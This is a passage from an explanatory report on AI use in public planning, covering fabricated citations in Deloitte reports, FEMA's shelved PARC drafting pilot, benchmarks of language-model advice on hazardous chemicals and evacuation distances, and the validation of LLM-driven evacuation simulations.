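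Deloitte told DEWR that its corrections "do not impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations". A department spokesman, quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), also said that the substance of the review was unchanged. Christopher Rudge, the University of Sydney academic credited with spotting the use of AI, disagreed. TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* quotes him as saying that "you cannot trust the recommendations" of a report built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method.

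Both positions are too broad, because a report of this kind contains several sorts of evidence. A false legal reference does not make an analysis of computer code wrong, but a legal argument that depended on a misquoted judgment is unsupported even if the code analysis is sound.

The defence also conflates two claims. The first is that the writers would have recommended the same thing without the false sources. This is quite likely if they wrote the text first and used AI to fill in the citations, which is roughly what Deloitte describes. The second is that good evidence supports the recommendation. The first claim doesn't establish the second, and if anything makes it more doubtful, because a source added after the conclusion was never the reason for it. A firm that can delete sources without changing any recommendations may have had enough other evidence for them, or may never have based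 them on research.

Newfoundland and Labrador's health department gave a more specific defence. It told Brake that the plan's long-term value lies in a model for forecasting staff numbers, and that the false citations "in the report summary" did not affect the model, though the respiratory therapy citation is on page 207. The department may well be right about the model, which could run on headcounts, retirements and population figures without the false papers. NL Health Services, the province's health authority, has already introduced a planning tool developed with Deloitte. But knowing that the province will be short of, say, 200 nurses isn't enough to decide whether to spend money on bonuses, local training or virtual care. For those questions the plan used research papers, some of which were false.

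Whether a false source matters depends on the claim. Few people would doubt that respiratory therapists were under more stress in the pandemic, and a real source would be easy to find. But whether incentives save money depends on figures that MacLeod's team never had. Suppose a hospital pays 100 nurses a bonus of C$10,000 each, and replacing a nurse costs C$60,000. The bonuses cost C$1 million, so the hospital breaks even if they keep about 17 nurses who would otherwise have left. If they keep only ten, the hospital loses C$400,000, and if they keep 20, it gains C$200,000.

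To test the defence, a reader would first need to know which claims each recommendation depends on, and which of those claims had a false source. For each false source, the authors should name a real one that supports the same claim, or say that they are relying on interviews or their own judgement. If the best real study supports only a weaker claim, the wording should change, and perhaps the recommendation too. For the forecasting model, a reader would need its inputs and assumptions, with the origin of each. For the Australian report, they would need to know whether the legal argument still holds when the court case is described correctly.

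Somebody other than the author should check the sources. Deloitte called its check of the Australian report an "Independent Review", but the firm's own chief risk officer directed it. Dated drafts would also help, since they show whether a source was added before or after the sentence it supports. Deloitte emailed DEWR copies of both documents with every revision marked, but the subject line was "Not for distribution", and the released file contains the email without the attachments.

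## Emergency plans drafted by language models: FEMA's pilot and tests of the advice

In South Africa, Australia and Canada, outsiders found the false sources after publication. By contrast, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tested its AI tool before letting communities rely on it. The 2024 pilot used a language model to draft parts of local emergency plans, and FEMA found gaps in the tool and never released it. But emergency managers, many of whom work alone, now use ordinary chatbots for the same work, and there is little good evidence on how well those chatbots do it.

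### A planning assistant for two regions

A hazard mitigation plan is a state or local plan for reducing losses from natural hazards. It might list the streets that flood, estimate how often they do, and propose a larger culvert. Local governments need an approved plan to receive certain federal grants, and they must update it every five years. Two of the grant programmes that require a plan allocated over $3 billion in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FEMA's information sheet *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*. A small town can miss out on these grants if nobody has time to write the plan.

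FEMA wanted PARC to make the writing easier by drafting sections from public sources, which local officials would then adapt to their community. It hoped this would leave officials more time for public meetings and for choosing projects. FEMA picked Region II (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) and Region VI (Texas and four neighbouring states) because their communities were varied and at different stages of planning. Participants took online training in AI and in writing prompts. FEMA also promised "rigorous data checks" and human review of the output.

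The public sources included other communities' mitigation plans. A model that draws on 50 county plans can reproduce the structure that FEMA expects, but it can also describe a levee that is in another county, or write about flooding in terms general enough to suit any county on the Gulf coast. That kind of generality was the main weakness of Tromsø's school report. FEMA does not appear to have published any of PARC's drafts, so it is unclear whether either problem occurred.

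PARC was one of three generative AI pilots at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department. In October 2024 DHS announced that all three tests had been successful, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. Its comments on FEMA's pilot were more modest, calling helping users to understand AI and getting feedback from communities "an important first step". In January 2025 DHS used the three pilots as examples in a playbook for other public bodies, according to Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector*. The playbook's lessons included checking existing technology before deployment and monitoring tools continuously.

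Seven months later, FEMA gave a less favourable account in its *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* (2025), a filing on the paperwork that mitigation plans involve. The pilot had revealed "gaps in the beta tool" that needed more research and testing, so FEMA did not deploy the tool. The pilot was inactive by then, and DHS had no plans for further research.

Both accounts can be true, because a pilot can succeed by exposing a tool's faults before anyone relies on it. But FEMA did not describe the gaps. The drafts may have contained invented facts or left out hazards, or the software may have been awkward to use. A county choosing a commercial planning tool today would want to know which. Without an error rate or a list of faults, PARC shows only that FEMA considered one tool from 2024 unready.

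### What FEMA's approval covers

A county that drafts its plan with a chatbot must still submit it for two reviews. The state's hazard mitigation officer reads the plan first and sends it to FEMA's regional office, which usually gives the final approval. Reviewers fill in a checklist, FEMA's *Local Mitigation Plan Review Tool*, to record whether the plan addresses every requirement.

According to FEMA's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Guide* (2022), a local mitigation plan must cover every natural hazard that can affect the area, or justify leaving out a common one. For each hazard, it must give the location, the range of likely intensities, past events and the probability of future ones. It must also identify who took part, describe how the public could contribute during drafting, and explain which existing studies the planners used and how. The *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Side-by-Side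 Comparison* (2025) from Cal OES, California's emergency services office, shows that the revised guide, which took effect in April 2025, keeps the question about how the plan was prepared and who was involved.

Reviewers can check some of this against FEMA's own records. FEMA publishes the official flood maps and knows which federal disasters have affected a county, so a reviewer has a fair chance of noticing that a draft has left out a hurricane or misplaced a flood zone. A reviewer in a regional office would find it much harder to know whether a creek flooded 12 or 120 homes in 2011.

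The requirement on sources is another weak point, because planners can meet it with a narrative or with citations, and reviewers do not have to open the studies. A plan that cited an invented drainage study would break the rules, since FEMA expects factual evidence of how planners did their work. But if the plan also included a plausible paragraph on how the county had used the study, a reviewer could easily mark the requirement as met. Vermont Emergency Management's *Local Mitigation Planning Policy Vermont Supplemental Aid* (2024) warns planners that a list of sources with no explanation is not sufficient. The reference list attached to South Africa's immigration paper would have failed that rule. The rule would be less effective against fabricated sources from a language model, which can write the explanation as easily as the list.

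The same problem could affect the account of public involvement. The plan needs only a narrative description of it, without minutes or sign-in sheets, so a model asked to complete this section could describe a workshop that nobody held. However, the local officials who read the draft should catch this error because they would know whether they had held one.

Wrong numbers can also pass the review. Planners may call a flood "likely" only if they define the word with a figure. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of flooding each year, but an AI draft gives the chance as 10%. Either figure meets the requirement. If each flood would cost the county $10 million, a new bridge that prevented the damage would save an average of $100,000 a year, but the savings based on the draft would be $1 million a year. The county could rank the wrong project first for five years.

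FEMA describes the checklist as a way to document compliance with the regulations, and reviewers can't reasonably be expected to survey every creek. Approval is decent evidence that a plan is complete, but county officials may mistake it for evidence that the plan is accurate. Errors can also outlast the five years, because officials may keep an old risk assessment if little has changed, provided they document that they reviewed it and that it is still accurate.

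Faster drafting may not fix the plans' problems. Colorado's emergency management division told FEMA that risk data change little in five years, and that having to propose at least one action for every hazard often produces long lists of actions that are infeasible or lack local support. A language model would make these lists less work to write, but the actions would be no easier to carry out. The division wanted a longer planning cycle and fewer, more realistic actions.

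### Small offices and untested products

Companies already sell many alternatives to PARC. In the RAND report *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026) identified 1,179 AI products from 717 companies that could support emergency management in the United States. They divided the work into 45 task areas and found at least nine products for each. Preparedness accounted for 12% of the products, response for 53% and recovery for 36%. More than 40% were general-purpose products not designed for emergencies.

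Jensen and colleagues counted the products available, relying almost entirely on public information, and did not observe which ones offices use or how well they perform. They say research is still needed on whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would evaluate products as a consumer magazine does.

They also found that most of the products need a continuous internet connection, which a disaster can cut, and that 68% of the companies do not publicly advertise 24-hour technical support. An office that keeps its shelter plan in such a tool could lose access to it early in a hurricane, so it should at least print a copy.

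The evidence on how emergency managers use AI comes from the AI for Disasters and Emergencies (AIDE) Initiative, the project for which RAND made its count. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. The participants were not a random sample, and those who attended the workshops were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues were.

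The participants mentioned language models more often than any other kind of AI. They used them for research, summaries, exercise scenarios and plans for current incidents, and a few officials also hoped to use them to draft public warnings. Some had a model their employer had approved, while others used personal accounts, as officials in Tromsø did. Participants whose organisations had not approved a model worried that staff, especially less experienced ones, would miss errors and base recommendations on them. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a case study based on workshops with American emergency managers, describes similar concerns about accuracy and overreliance.

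The worry about inexperienced staff fits the mammogram experiment, in which wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most. But many offices have no senior colleague to ask. Greenberg and Anderson cite research showing that more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and that nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. One participant, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses language models at night to research the plans he works on during the day, and he is the only person available to check the output.

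One jurisdiction follows a "trust but verify" rule, under which an experienced planner validates the output when a language model assesses plans against set criteria. The rule suits offices that have an experienced planner. A one-person office could instead ask a neighbouring county or the state to check the few facts its plan most depends on, and offer to do the same in return.

Offices should have time to verify drafts if the tools work as well as some participants report. One state official said that an internal language model had cut the time needed to prepare requests for federal disaster declarations from several days to hours. If a draft that used to take three eight-hour days now takes three hours, an office could spend four hours verifying it and still save about two days.

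Some of a plan's value comes from writing it, and checking the plan's facts does not measure that value. Participants told Greenberg and Anderson that planning helps the people who will respond to a disaster get to know one another. "The plan is nothing, planning is everything," one said. A county might therefore have an accurate plan but be less prepared, because the fire chief and the hospital manager never had to argue about it. FEMA, however, designed PARC in the hope that faster drafting would leave more time for such conversations. The outcome depends on how officials use the time they save, which nobody seems to have measured.

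### Plans that resemble human plans

In *DisasterResponseGPT* (2023), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory made an early attempt to judge whole plans written by language models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard some planning guidelines from FEMA and a fictional disaster in which an earthquake in California had set off a landslide that destroyed houses and blocked the main road into a small city. The available teams were a crew with heavy machinery, two search units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team. Each model proposed three plans, and a user chose one and refined it.

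Goecks and Waytowich concluded that the resulting plans were comparable to one written by a human. They based this on one scenario and one human plan, and made the comparison themselves, without outside raters or a scoring scale. The three models are long obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but the plans show why this kind of comparison is weak evidence.

All three models' plans covered the road, the unstable hill and the survivors. GPT-4's plan had the geotechnical team stabilise the hill before anyone cleared the road, whereas the human planner asked it only to assess the risk of another slide. GPT-3.5 proposed draining water from the slope, although the scenario gave an earthquake as the cause and did not mention water. It also assigned the only medical team to two separate searches. The human plan was flawed too, because it sent a search unit into the city by an alternative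 route, although the scenario described the city as cut off and mentioned no such route.

An experienced engineer might prefer any of these plans or reject them all. Resemblance to the human plan is a poor guide to quality, because the human may have made a mistake and a better plan would look different. Each model also had to explain why its plan was feasible and suitable, but these explanations do not verify the plans.

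*EpiPlanAgent* (2025) uses a stricter method for epidemic response. Three independent public health experts score each list of tasks by the percentage of essential actions from national guidelines that it includes. This method is good at finding omissions and does not require the plan to resemble another plan. It is less suited to finding commission errors before they happen, since a list with every essential action would score 100% even if it also included a dangerous one.

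### Chemical advice compared with a guidebook

Chemical accidents allow a firmer test because official answers already exist. American fire crews use the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a 400-page manual that links hazardous chemicals to instructions. *ChEmREF* (Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta, 2025) combines the guidebook with a public chemistry database in a test covering 1,035 chemicals.

The test follows the order of a real response, starting with identifying the chemical. A truck's placard may show only the number 1120, which the model must identify as tert-butyl alcohol. An answer counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

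The model then has to give advice on six topics: fire or explosion, health, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. Surana and colleagues used 100 chemicals, each written in four notations, which made 2,400 requests across the six topics. A GPT-4 model compared each answer with the guidebook and gave it no, half or full credit. Finally, the models answered 865 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes on hazardous materials.

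Surana and colleagues tested six models. Med42 had extra training in medicine and ChemLLM in chemistry, while the others were general-purpose models.

| Model | Advice score | Average relative error in quantities | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.7% | 2.0 | 63.9% |
| Med42 | 50.8% | 3.7 | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 5.1 | 60.0% |
| ChemLLM | 46.3% | 120.0 | 47.3% |
| Phi-3 | 42.7% | 3.8 | 49.0% |
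| Phi-4 | 25.2% | 2.8 | 60.0% |

On average, the models converted one formal chemical notation into another correctly 91.7% of the time. When the task involved common names, synonyms or placard numbers, which are what responders usually have, the figure fell to 60.5%. If a model misidentifies a chemical, people can get hurt even when its advice is correct for the chemical it named.

Many answers were broadly right but incomplete, for example recommending protective equipment without mentioning gloves or eye protection. An advice score of around 50% therefore does not mean that half the advice was false. A responder who follows an incomplete answer could easily make an omission error.

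The scores are uncertain. One of the researchers, an emergency medical technician with five years of field experience, re-marked a sample of the answers. The technician and the automatic grader gave GPT-4o almost the same average, 68.8% and 69.3%, but agreed on only 76% of its answers, so many of their disagreements must have cancelled out. The automatic grader also gave Phi-4 an average of 86.5% in the sample but 25.2% in the full test, a gap that is hard to explain. Small differences between the models' advice scores therefore mean very little.

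### A 330-foot evacuation radius

Surana and colleagues looked separately at quantities, such as how far to evacuate people or how long to keep them away. Their example is an ammonia leak in which a responder might advise an evacuation distance of 330 feet.

The models often gave no usable figure. When the guidebook's answer included a quantity, they gave one of the same kind, such as a distance where the guidebook gave a distance, in only 20% of cases. Advice to "evacuate the surrounding area" is correct but doesn't give a police officer the distance needed to decide which streets to close.

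For the answers that did include a suitable quantity, Surana and colleagues calculated the relative error. This is the gap between the model's figure and the guidebook's, whether too high or too low, divided by the guidebook's figure. For the ammonia leak:

relative error = |330 − suggested radius| / 330

A suggestion of 660 feet has an error of 330/330, or 1, and a suggestion of 165 feet has an error of 165/330, or 0.5. The table also lists how many people would be inside each circle for a leak in a suburb with 5,000 residents per square mile.

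| Suggested radius | Relative error | Residents inside |
|---|---|---|
| 33 feet | 0.9 | Fewer than 1 |
| 165 feet | 0.5 | 15 |
| 330 feet | 0 | 61 |
| 660 feet | 1 | 245 |
| 3,300 feet | 9 | 6,100 |
| 39,930 feet | 120 | 900,000 |

The measure can penalize overestimates much more than underestimates. A radius cannot be less than zero, so the error of an underestimate cannot exceed 1, while the error of an overestimate has no limit. A suggestion of 33 feet scores slightly better than one of 660 feet, although it would leave almost everybody who should move where they were. Surana and colleagues call the measure "cautiousness", but a model with a low average error could still suggest dangerously small distances. It would be better to report underestimates separately, and to treat a tenth of the right distance as being as wrong as ten times the right distance.

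ChemLLM's average error was 120, and Surana and colleagues inspected its answers and found that it tended to overestimate. An overestimate of that size for the ammonia leak would mean evacuating everyone within about 7.6 miles. But the average also includes times and volumes, and a few extremely wrong answers can account for most of it. If 99 answers out of 100 were exactly right and the last was 12,001 times the correct figure, the average error would still be 120. The result is good evidence that nobody should have trusted ChemLLM with quantities, but it does not show that its typical answer was 120 times too high.

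GPT-4o had the lowest average error, at 2.0. An underestimate cannot have an error above 1, so some of GPT-4o's figures must have been about three times the guidebook's or more. The average leaves out every answer that lacked a suitable quantity.

Wrong quantities barely affected the overall advice scores. ChemLLM scored 46.3%, not far behind GPT-4o, despite enormous errors in its quantities. An emergency manager who reads a generated plan for general quality could make the same mistake as the grader, and should check the numbers separately.

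If the radius is too small, residents stay where the vapour can injure them, and fire crews may park inside the danger zone. Surana and colleagues warn that too large a radius could put unnecessary strain on the response. Police have to close more roads and find more buses. Traffic from streets that were never in danger can block the way out for people living beside the leak. Moving frail patients out of a hospital can injure them, and residents who would have been safe indoors with the windows shut may drive into the cloud.

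A somewhat larger radius can be reasonable, since some of the guidebook's distances are minimums and a commander may have good reason to go further if the wind is strong. But before evacuating 900,000 people, planners would need to know whether the roads could carry them. They now use simulated evacuees to study questions of this kind.

### Newer tests of safety advice

Much more capable models have since replaced all six that Surana and colleagues tested. Those six also had to answer from memory, whereas a fire crew could give a model the relevant page of the guidebook. Both points suggest that a current system would do considerably better, but no published test appears to have repeated the evacuation questions with current models. Researchers have been slow to switch to newer models. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, published in July 2026,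 still used GPT-4o.

The closest newer test covers the rules for shipping dangerous goods. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,678 questions. The best model did better than human practitioners on the multiple-choice questions, but every model was weakest at recalling the text of the rules and at deciding where on a ship to put a substance and what to keep away from it. Those placement decisions prevent fires and explosions at sea, and they require applying several rules at once. The rules also change every two years, so a model may remember an old edition.

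Most of the researchers work for NCB Hazcheck, a company that trains people in these rules and so has an interest in showing that human expertise is still necessary. Their finding is still plausible, and it should worry planners more than a low average score would, because an emergency manager who had seen the best model beat the professionals on a quiz would have good reason to trust it and might then rely on it for the decisions it handles worst.

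*HandsOnAid* (November 2026) tests a first-aid assistant that works offline, which most of the products in RAND's count cannot do. Four large language models graded its answers to 41 questions on a scale of 0 to 5 and separately checked each answer for dangerous advice, such as removing a tourniquet or giving water to an unconscious person. Extra training raised one small model's average grade from 1.26 to 2.34, but the number of answers that all four graders flagged as dangerous fell only from six to four.

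The assistant is far weaker than the models most officials use, so its scores cannot be applied to those models. The separate count of dangerous answers is worth copying because the average grade does not show them. Training nearly doubled the average grade, but about one answer in ten was still rated dangerous by every grader.

A county could test a planning tool in the same way before buying it, using questions about its own shelters, roads and chemical plants that it can answer from its records. The county would need to ask many questions, because a short test, like a spot check of a plan, can easily miss rare errors.

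## Simulated evacuations: when an AI model of a crowd can inform a plan

An emergency manager who knows how far to evacuate people still has to estimate how many will leave and which roads or exits they will choose. Drills help only partly with these estimates, because people at a drill know they are safe. Researchers have therefore long used agent-based simulations, in which many simulated individuals make decisions and the researcher observes the overall result. Some researchers now have language models make those decisions. The simulated people give fluent reasons for their choices, which makes the results easy to believe, but those reasons are not evidence that a real crowd would behave the same way.

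### How a language model runs an evacuation

*LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fire in a copy of a real office. Each simulated worker has a persona. In one example, a 37-year-old software engineer, described by adjectives such as "responsible" and "unfriendly", is sitting at a desk and receives an alert about a possible fire on another floor. A program puts the persona, the alert and the worker's earlier decisions into a prompt. The language model then chooses whether the worker evacuates, continues working or panics, and gives a reason of about 40 words.

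Ordinary software handles the rest of the simulation. If the worker evacuates, a movement program takes them to the nearest exit at 1.5 metres per second. A worker who continues gets a more serious alert 30 seconds later, up to a total of five alerts. A worker who panics stays put until an evacuating colleague comes within five metres, and the model's output then determines whether the colleague helps. The program keeps updating everyone's position and at the end counts the workers who left.

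In a conventional simulation, the modeller writes the decision to leave as a rule, such as "leave after the second alert, or as soon as three colleagues leave". Anyone can read this rule, change "three" to "five" and see what happens. But the modeller has to choose many such numbers, and written rules rarely cover how people interpret a vague announcement or search for their families.

A language model can respond to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, but this means there is no written rule to check when its response needs explaining. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of such simulations, calls it virtually impossible to determine why a model gave a particular output. The reason printed beside each choice doesn't solve this problem, because the same model wrote it.

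### An office fire and an attack in a plaza

Calzolari and colleagues simulated 600 workers, 100 with each of five personalities and 100 with a neutral one. All the neutral and conscientious workers evacuated, while most of the neurotic ones panicked. Only 20% of the extraverted workers evacuated. One extraverted worker saw thick smoke and flames but kept coding, explaining, "I'm comfortable at my desk and don't want to lose my progress".

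The experiment does not establish that extraverts ignore fires, because the prompt for an extraverted worker also described someone careless, irresponsible, unintelligent and relaxed. Any of those traits might explain staying at the desk. The researchers had set one trait high and the other four low to make the personalities distinct. The experiment does show that the wording of a persona changes the model's decisions, which is what they wanted to test. They left comparison with a real evacuation to future work.

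The share of people who evacuate can also depend on the mix of personalities the modeller chooses. If each group behaved as it did in this test, 60% of a crowd that was half neutral and half extraverted would evacuate. If only one person in eight were extraverted and the rest were neutral, 90% would evacuate. Nothing in the simulation shows which mix is closer to the staff of a real office.

*An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an armed attacker in a public plaza, in 64 runs with 11 pedestrians each. Each pedestrian has a private map, made of text characters, that shows only what is nearby, and a written memory of what they have seen and heard. A language model chooses where each pedestrian goes, and separate software allows only routes over ground that the pedestrian has already seen. Escaping pedestrians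 shout, and the software passes the direction and rough distance of each shout to anyone within hearing.

Of the 704 simulated pedestrians, 65.6% escaped and 28.7% were killed. Among those who learned of a usable exit, 89.5% escaped, compared with 1.05% of the others. The software's rules probably produced much of this difference, since a pedestrian can hardly walk to an exit they don't know about, so the result is weaker evidence for better exit signs than it appears.

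The mix of personalities explained almost none of the difference between those who escaped and those who did not, but in the office fire personality decided nearly everything. The prompts may account for some of this contrast. Ma and colleagues told the model that seeing the attacker was strong evidence of danger, whereas the office workers first heard only of a slight possibility of fire on another floor. A planner who wanted to know whether personality matters in an evacuation could get either answer, depending on which simulation they read.

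Ma and colleagues mainly compared their simulated groups with one another, but they also related individual cases to earlier research. For example, one pedestrian kept heading for a gate after learning it was closed, which they connected with experiments showing that familiarity with an exit influences people's choices. This makes the behaviour more believable, but it can't show how many people in a real attack would do the same.

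### Why believable people can add up to a wrong total

Larooij and Törnberg examined 35 papers in which language models played interacting people. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective judgement for validation, including 15 that used nothing else. In some, the researchers or paid raters judged whether the behaviour seemed human. In others, the researchers argued that the results resembled a well-known social pattern. Some had a language model judge the simulation, which is circular. The papers covered subjects such as social media, economic games and epidemics, but the same weakness affects simulated evacuations.

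Validation means testing whether a simulation matches real behaviour in the ways its intended use requires. A simulation for training volunteers to calm people down needs realistic conversation, but that doesn't help estimate how long a road will take to clear, which requires the right number of cars.

Suppose a town has 10,000 cars and one road out, which carries 1,500 cars an hour, and a wildfire will cut the road in 5 hours. If 60% of the cars leave at once, the road takes 6,000/1,500 = 4 hours to clear. If 90% leave, it takes 9,000/1,500 = 6 hours. A planner whose simulation predicts 60% will think there is an hour to spare, but if 90% leave, 1,500 cars will still be in the queue when the fire cuts the road. It is also dangerous if the planner expects 90% to leave and only 60% do, because 3,000 more cars than expected will still be at home, and there may be too few firefighters to knock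 on doors.

The people in both simulations could be equally convincing. In each, one family might leave because the smoke frightens the children while another stays to protect its horses, as real families might. The simulations differ only in how often each story occurs, which a reader cannot judge from the stories themselves.

Adding more simulated people does not solve the problem. If 10,000 drivers decided independently, chance would usually move the share who stay by no more than about one percentage point. But the same model generates every decision, so if it makes drivers too willing to stay, that share will be just as wrong with a million drivers as with a thousand. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) lists bias and a lack of behavioural diversity among known concerns about such models. In one social media simulation that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, the simulated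 users were more prone to herd behaviour than real people are. A similar fault in an evacuation model could make almost everybody leave together, or almost everybody stay.

### Predictions tested on wildfire survivors

*From Perceptions to Decisions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's predictions with residents' survey answers about whether they evacuated during three wildfires in California and Colorado. The model predicts whether each resident left, using that person's other survey answers, and does not simulate a crowd. It first summarises how threatened the resident felt and how much risk they saw to their home and neighbourhood. It then reasons towards a yes or no, using notes on its earlier mistakes in similar cases.

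With data from all three fires combined, the best version made correct predictions for 89.5% of the residents it was tested on. A hybrid choice model, a conventional statistical method that also estimates people's perceptions of risk, was correct for 73.2%. Chen and colleagues then gave the system a harder test. It learned from Colorado's Marshall Fire, where 54% of respondents had left, and had to predict what people did in California's Kincade Fire, where 81% had left. Its predictions were correct for 76.5% of them.

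A road planner would care more about the total, which can be worked out from the published results. The system correctly identified 74.2% of those who left, and wrongly predicted that 13.3% of those who stayed would leave:

0.814 × 0.742 + 0.186 × 0.133 ≈ 0.63

It would therefore have predicted that 63% of residents would leave, when 81% did. The table shows the same calculation for the other methods tested, with each result applied to the invented town with 10,000 cars.

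| Method, tested on the Kincade Fire | Residents predicted correctly | Predicted share leaving | Time to clear the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| What residents reported | – | 81% | 5.4 hours |
| System by Chen and colleagues, using Claude 3.5 | 76.5% | 63% | 4.2 hours |
| Random forest, a machine-learning method | 80.0% | 100% | 6.7 hours |
| GPT-4o without the added system | 73.3% | 84% | 5.6 hours |
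| Hybrid choice model | 67.8% | 59% | 3.9 hours |
| Logistic regression | 65.0% | 77% | 5.1 hours |

The random forest was right about the most residents, but only because it predicted that everyone would leave. GPT-4o recognised only 23% of those who stayed, but it came closest to the total number who left because, by luck, its mistakes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. When the researchers swapped the fires, GPT-4o would have predicted that about 80% of residents would leave the Marshall Fire. The system by Chen and colleagues did much better there, missing the total by well under ten percentage points. An office choosing a method should ask for its error in the total as well as its accuracy for individuals, with results from several fires.

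Even an accurate version of this system would be hard to use before a fire, because it relies on answers that residents gave months after one, including what warnings they had received and how much danger they had felt. It also predicts whether people leave but not when, and the time a road takes to clear could be very different if half the town waits until dark. The model also tended to rate residents' sense of risk near the middle of the scale, although Chen and colleagues note that very high or very low perceptions of risk often drive the decision to leave or stay.

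### A graduation ceremony with 13,000 simulated people

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a simulation that officials did use. The researchers worked for 16 months with five university officials responsible for emergency preparedness and crisis communication. The two groups met every few weeks during the busiest periods, and the officials' criticisms shaped each new version.

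In the first version, 100 simulated students reacted online to a lockdown announcement. The officials cared about misinformation but doubted that the simulation could help, because nobody could compare it with a real emergency, when much of the conversation would take place in private channels. The group therefore switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, an event they could watch for themselves.

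The next version placed 500 students in a simplified stadium. The officials noticed that it lacked aisles, volunteers and people with disabilities, so the researchers added them and increased the crowd to 3,000. One official then saw that the worst delays began where students heading for distant gates collided with others, well before the exits. The officials used recordings of the simulation to train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

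At that ceremony, the researchers saw that more than half of the crowd were family and friends, and that students trying to find them caused the worst congestion. The 3,000-person simulation had included no families, so volunteers had trained with recordings that left out the main cause of crowding. There was no emergency that day, so the omission did no known harm, but it shows that a simulation can come into use before anyone has compared it with a real crowd.

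The final version simulated nearly 13,000 people, including families. GPT-4.1 generated their messages and actions, while written rules controlled walking and collisions. Three officials judged that the simulated routine exit matched their experience. One said that it "mirrored the 20 minutes" that they had all seen, and that this gave them "some baseline trust". The group then used the simulation to explore severe weather and a bomb threat.

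Moving the volunteers, one of the officials' first ideas, made little difference to the evacuation time. With an unused exit in the northwest corner opened, 80% of the crowd left in 23.0% less time in the severe weather scenario. An official suggested another exit, behind the stage, but the group dropped the idea when the simulation showed it was less effective.

In August 2025, the officials adopted new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. They sent the northwest exit to a formal feasibility review. Some changes were beyond their control because the local police take command in a bomb threat.

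The simulation's match with the May ceremony is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers rebuilt the simulation after watching that ceremony. A more convincing test would be to write down, before the next ceremony, the simulation's predictions of how long the stadium will take to empty and how many people will use each exit. Volunteers with counters could then check them.

A routine ceremony also can't show what people do when they hear that there is a bomb, though it can show whether the simulation has the right layout and walking speeds, and whether families meet where it predicts. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that they did not test whether the new procedures make anyone safer.

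They call extending trust from familiar scenes to unfamiliar ones a "trust bootstrap" and see it as a way to make simulations useful, but it could also lead to automation bias. Like the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, an official who has seen the simulation get the easy cases right may stop questioning it just when it starts simulating events that nobody has observed.

In this case the officials seem to have been fairly careful. Separate procedures for a storm and a bomb threat make sense without any simulation, and telling volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones is easy to reverse. The proposal to open the exit depended most on the simulation's figures, and it went to a further review.

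### Strict conditions or early exploration

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) calls for governments to meet firm conditions before they use simulations of society to inform consequential decisions. The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes, and should be able to challenge the results. Whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. The official record should name the person or body responsible for each important choice, so that the developer, the agency and the politician can't simply blame one another.

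They worry that even a result with caveats can gain authority once it enters an official record, and that planners may treat it as an established baseline in later decisions. A figure such as "60% will leave" could spread as the false football match did in Birmingham, and would be harder to disprove because nobody can look up how many people will flee a fire that has not happened.

Luo and colleagues also worry about misuse. A simulation that helps a stadium find its weakest exit could also help an attacker find it. Better validation would increase this risk, so the risk needs a separate remedy, such as restricting access to the detailed results.

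Li and colleagues' experience is the best argument for using simulations earlier. Faulty versions of their simulation prompted officials to share knowledge they had not mentioned in interviews. One official saw everyone walking at the same speed and asked about people who would need a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate might bring at least two relatives. A third remembered the bleachers, which hold several thousand people but have fewer volunteers. The simulation did not have to be accurate for this, because the officials could check each point against what they knew.

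A rule requiring independent validation before anyone ran a scenario would have prevented these conversations. It would be especially hard on small emergency offices, which could not afford a 16-month project. But Luo and colleagues intend their conditions for consequential decisions, so the two sides disagree less than it appears.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers a sensible way to reconcile them. It would require modest checks when a simulation only suggests ideas, stronger ones when it is used to explain why something happens, and the strongest when it supports a policy. If a simulation makes an official wonder whether a ramp is wide enough, someone can measure the ramp, but inspecting a new exit can't confirm a simulation's prediction that it will cut evacuation time by 23.0%.

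The same simulation run can both raise questions for planners and produce an evacuation time. An official who watches a replay for ideas may remember the time and repeat it at a budget meeting. Planners could reduce this risk by hiding the times during exploratory sessions. They should also avoid treating the simulation's scenarios as a complete list. Overlooking a power cut because the simulation never included one is an omission error.

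### Checks before a number enters a plan

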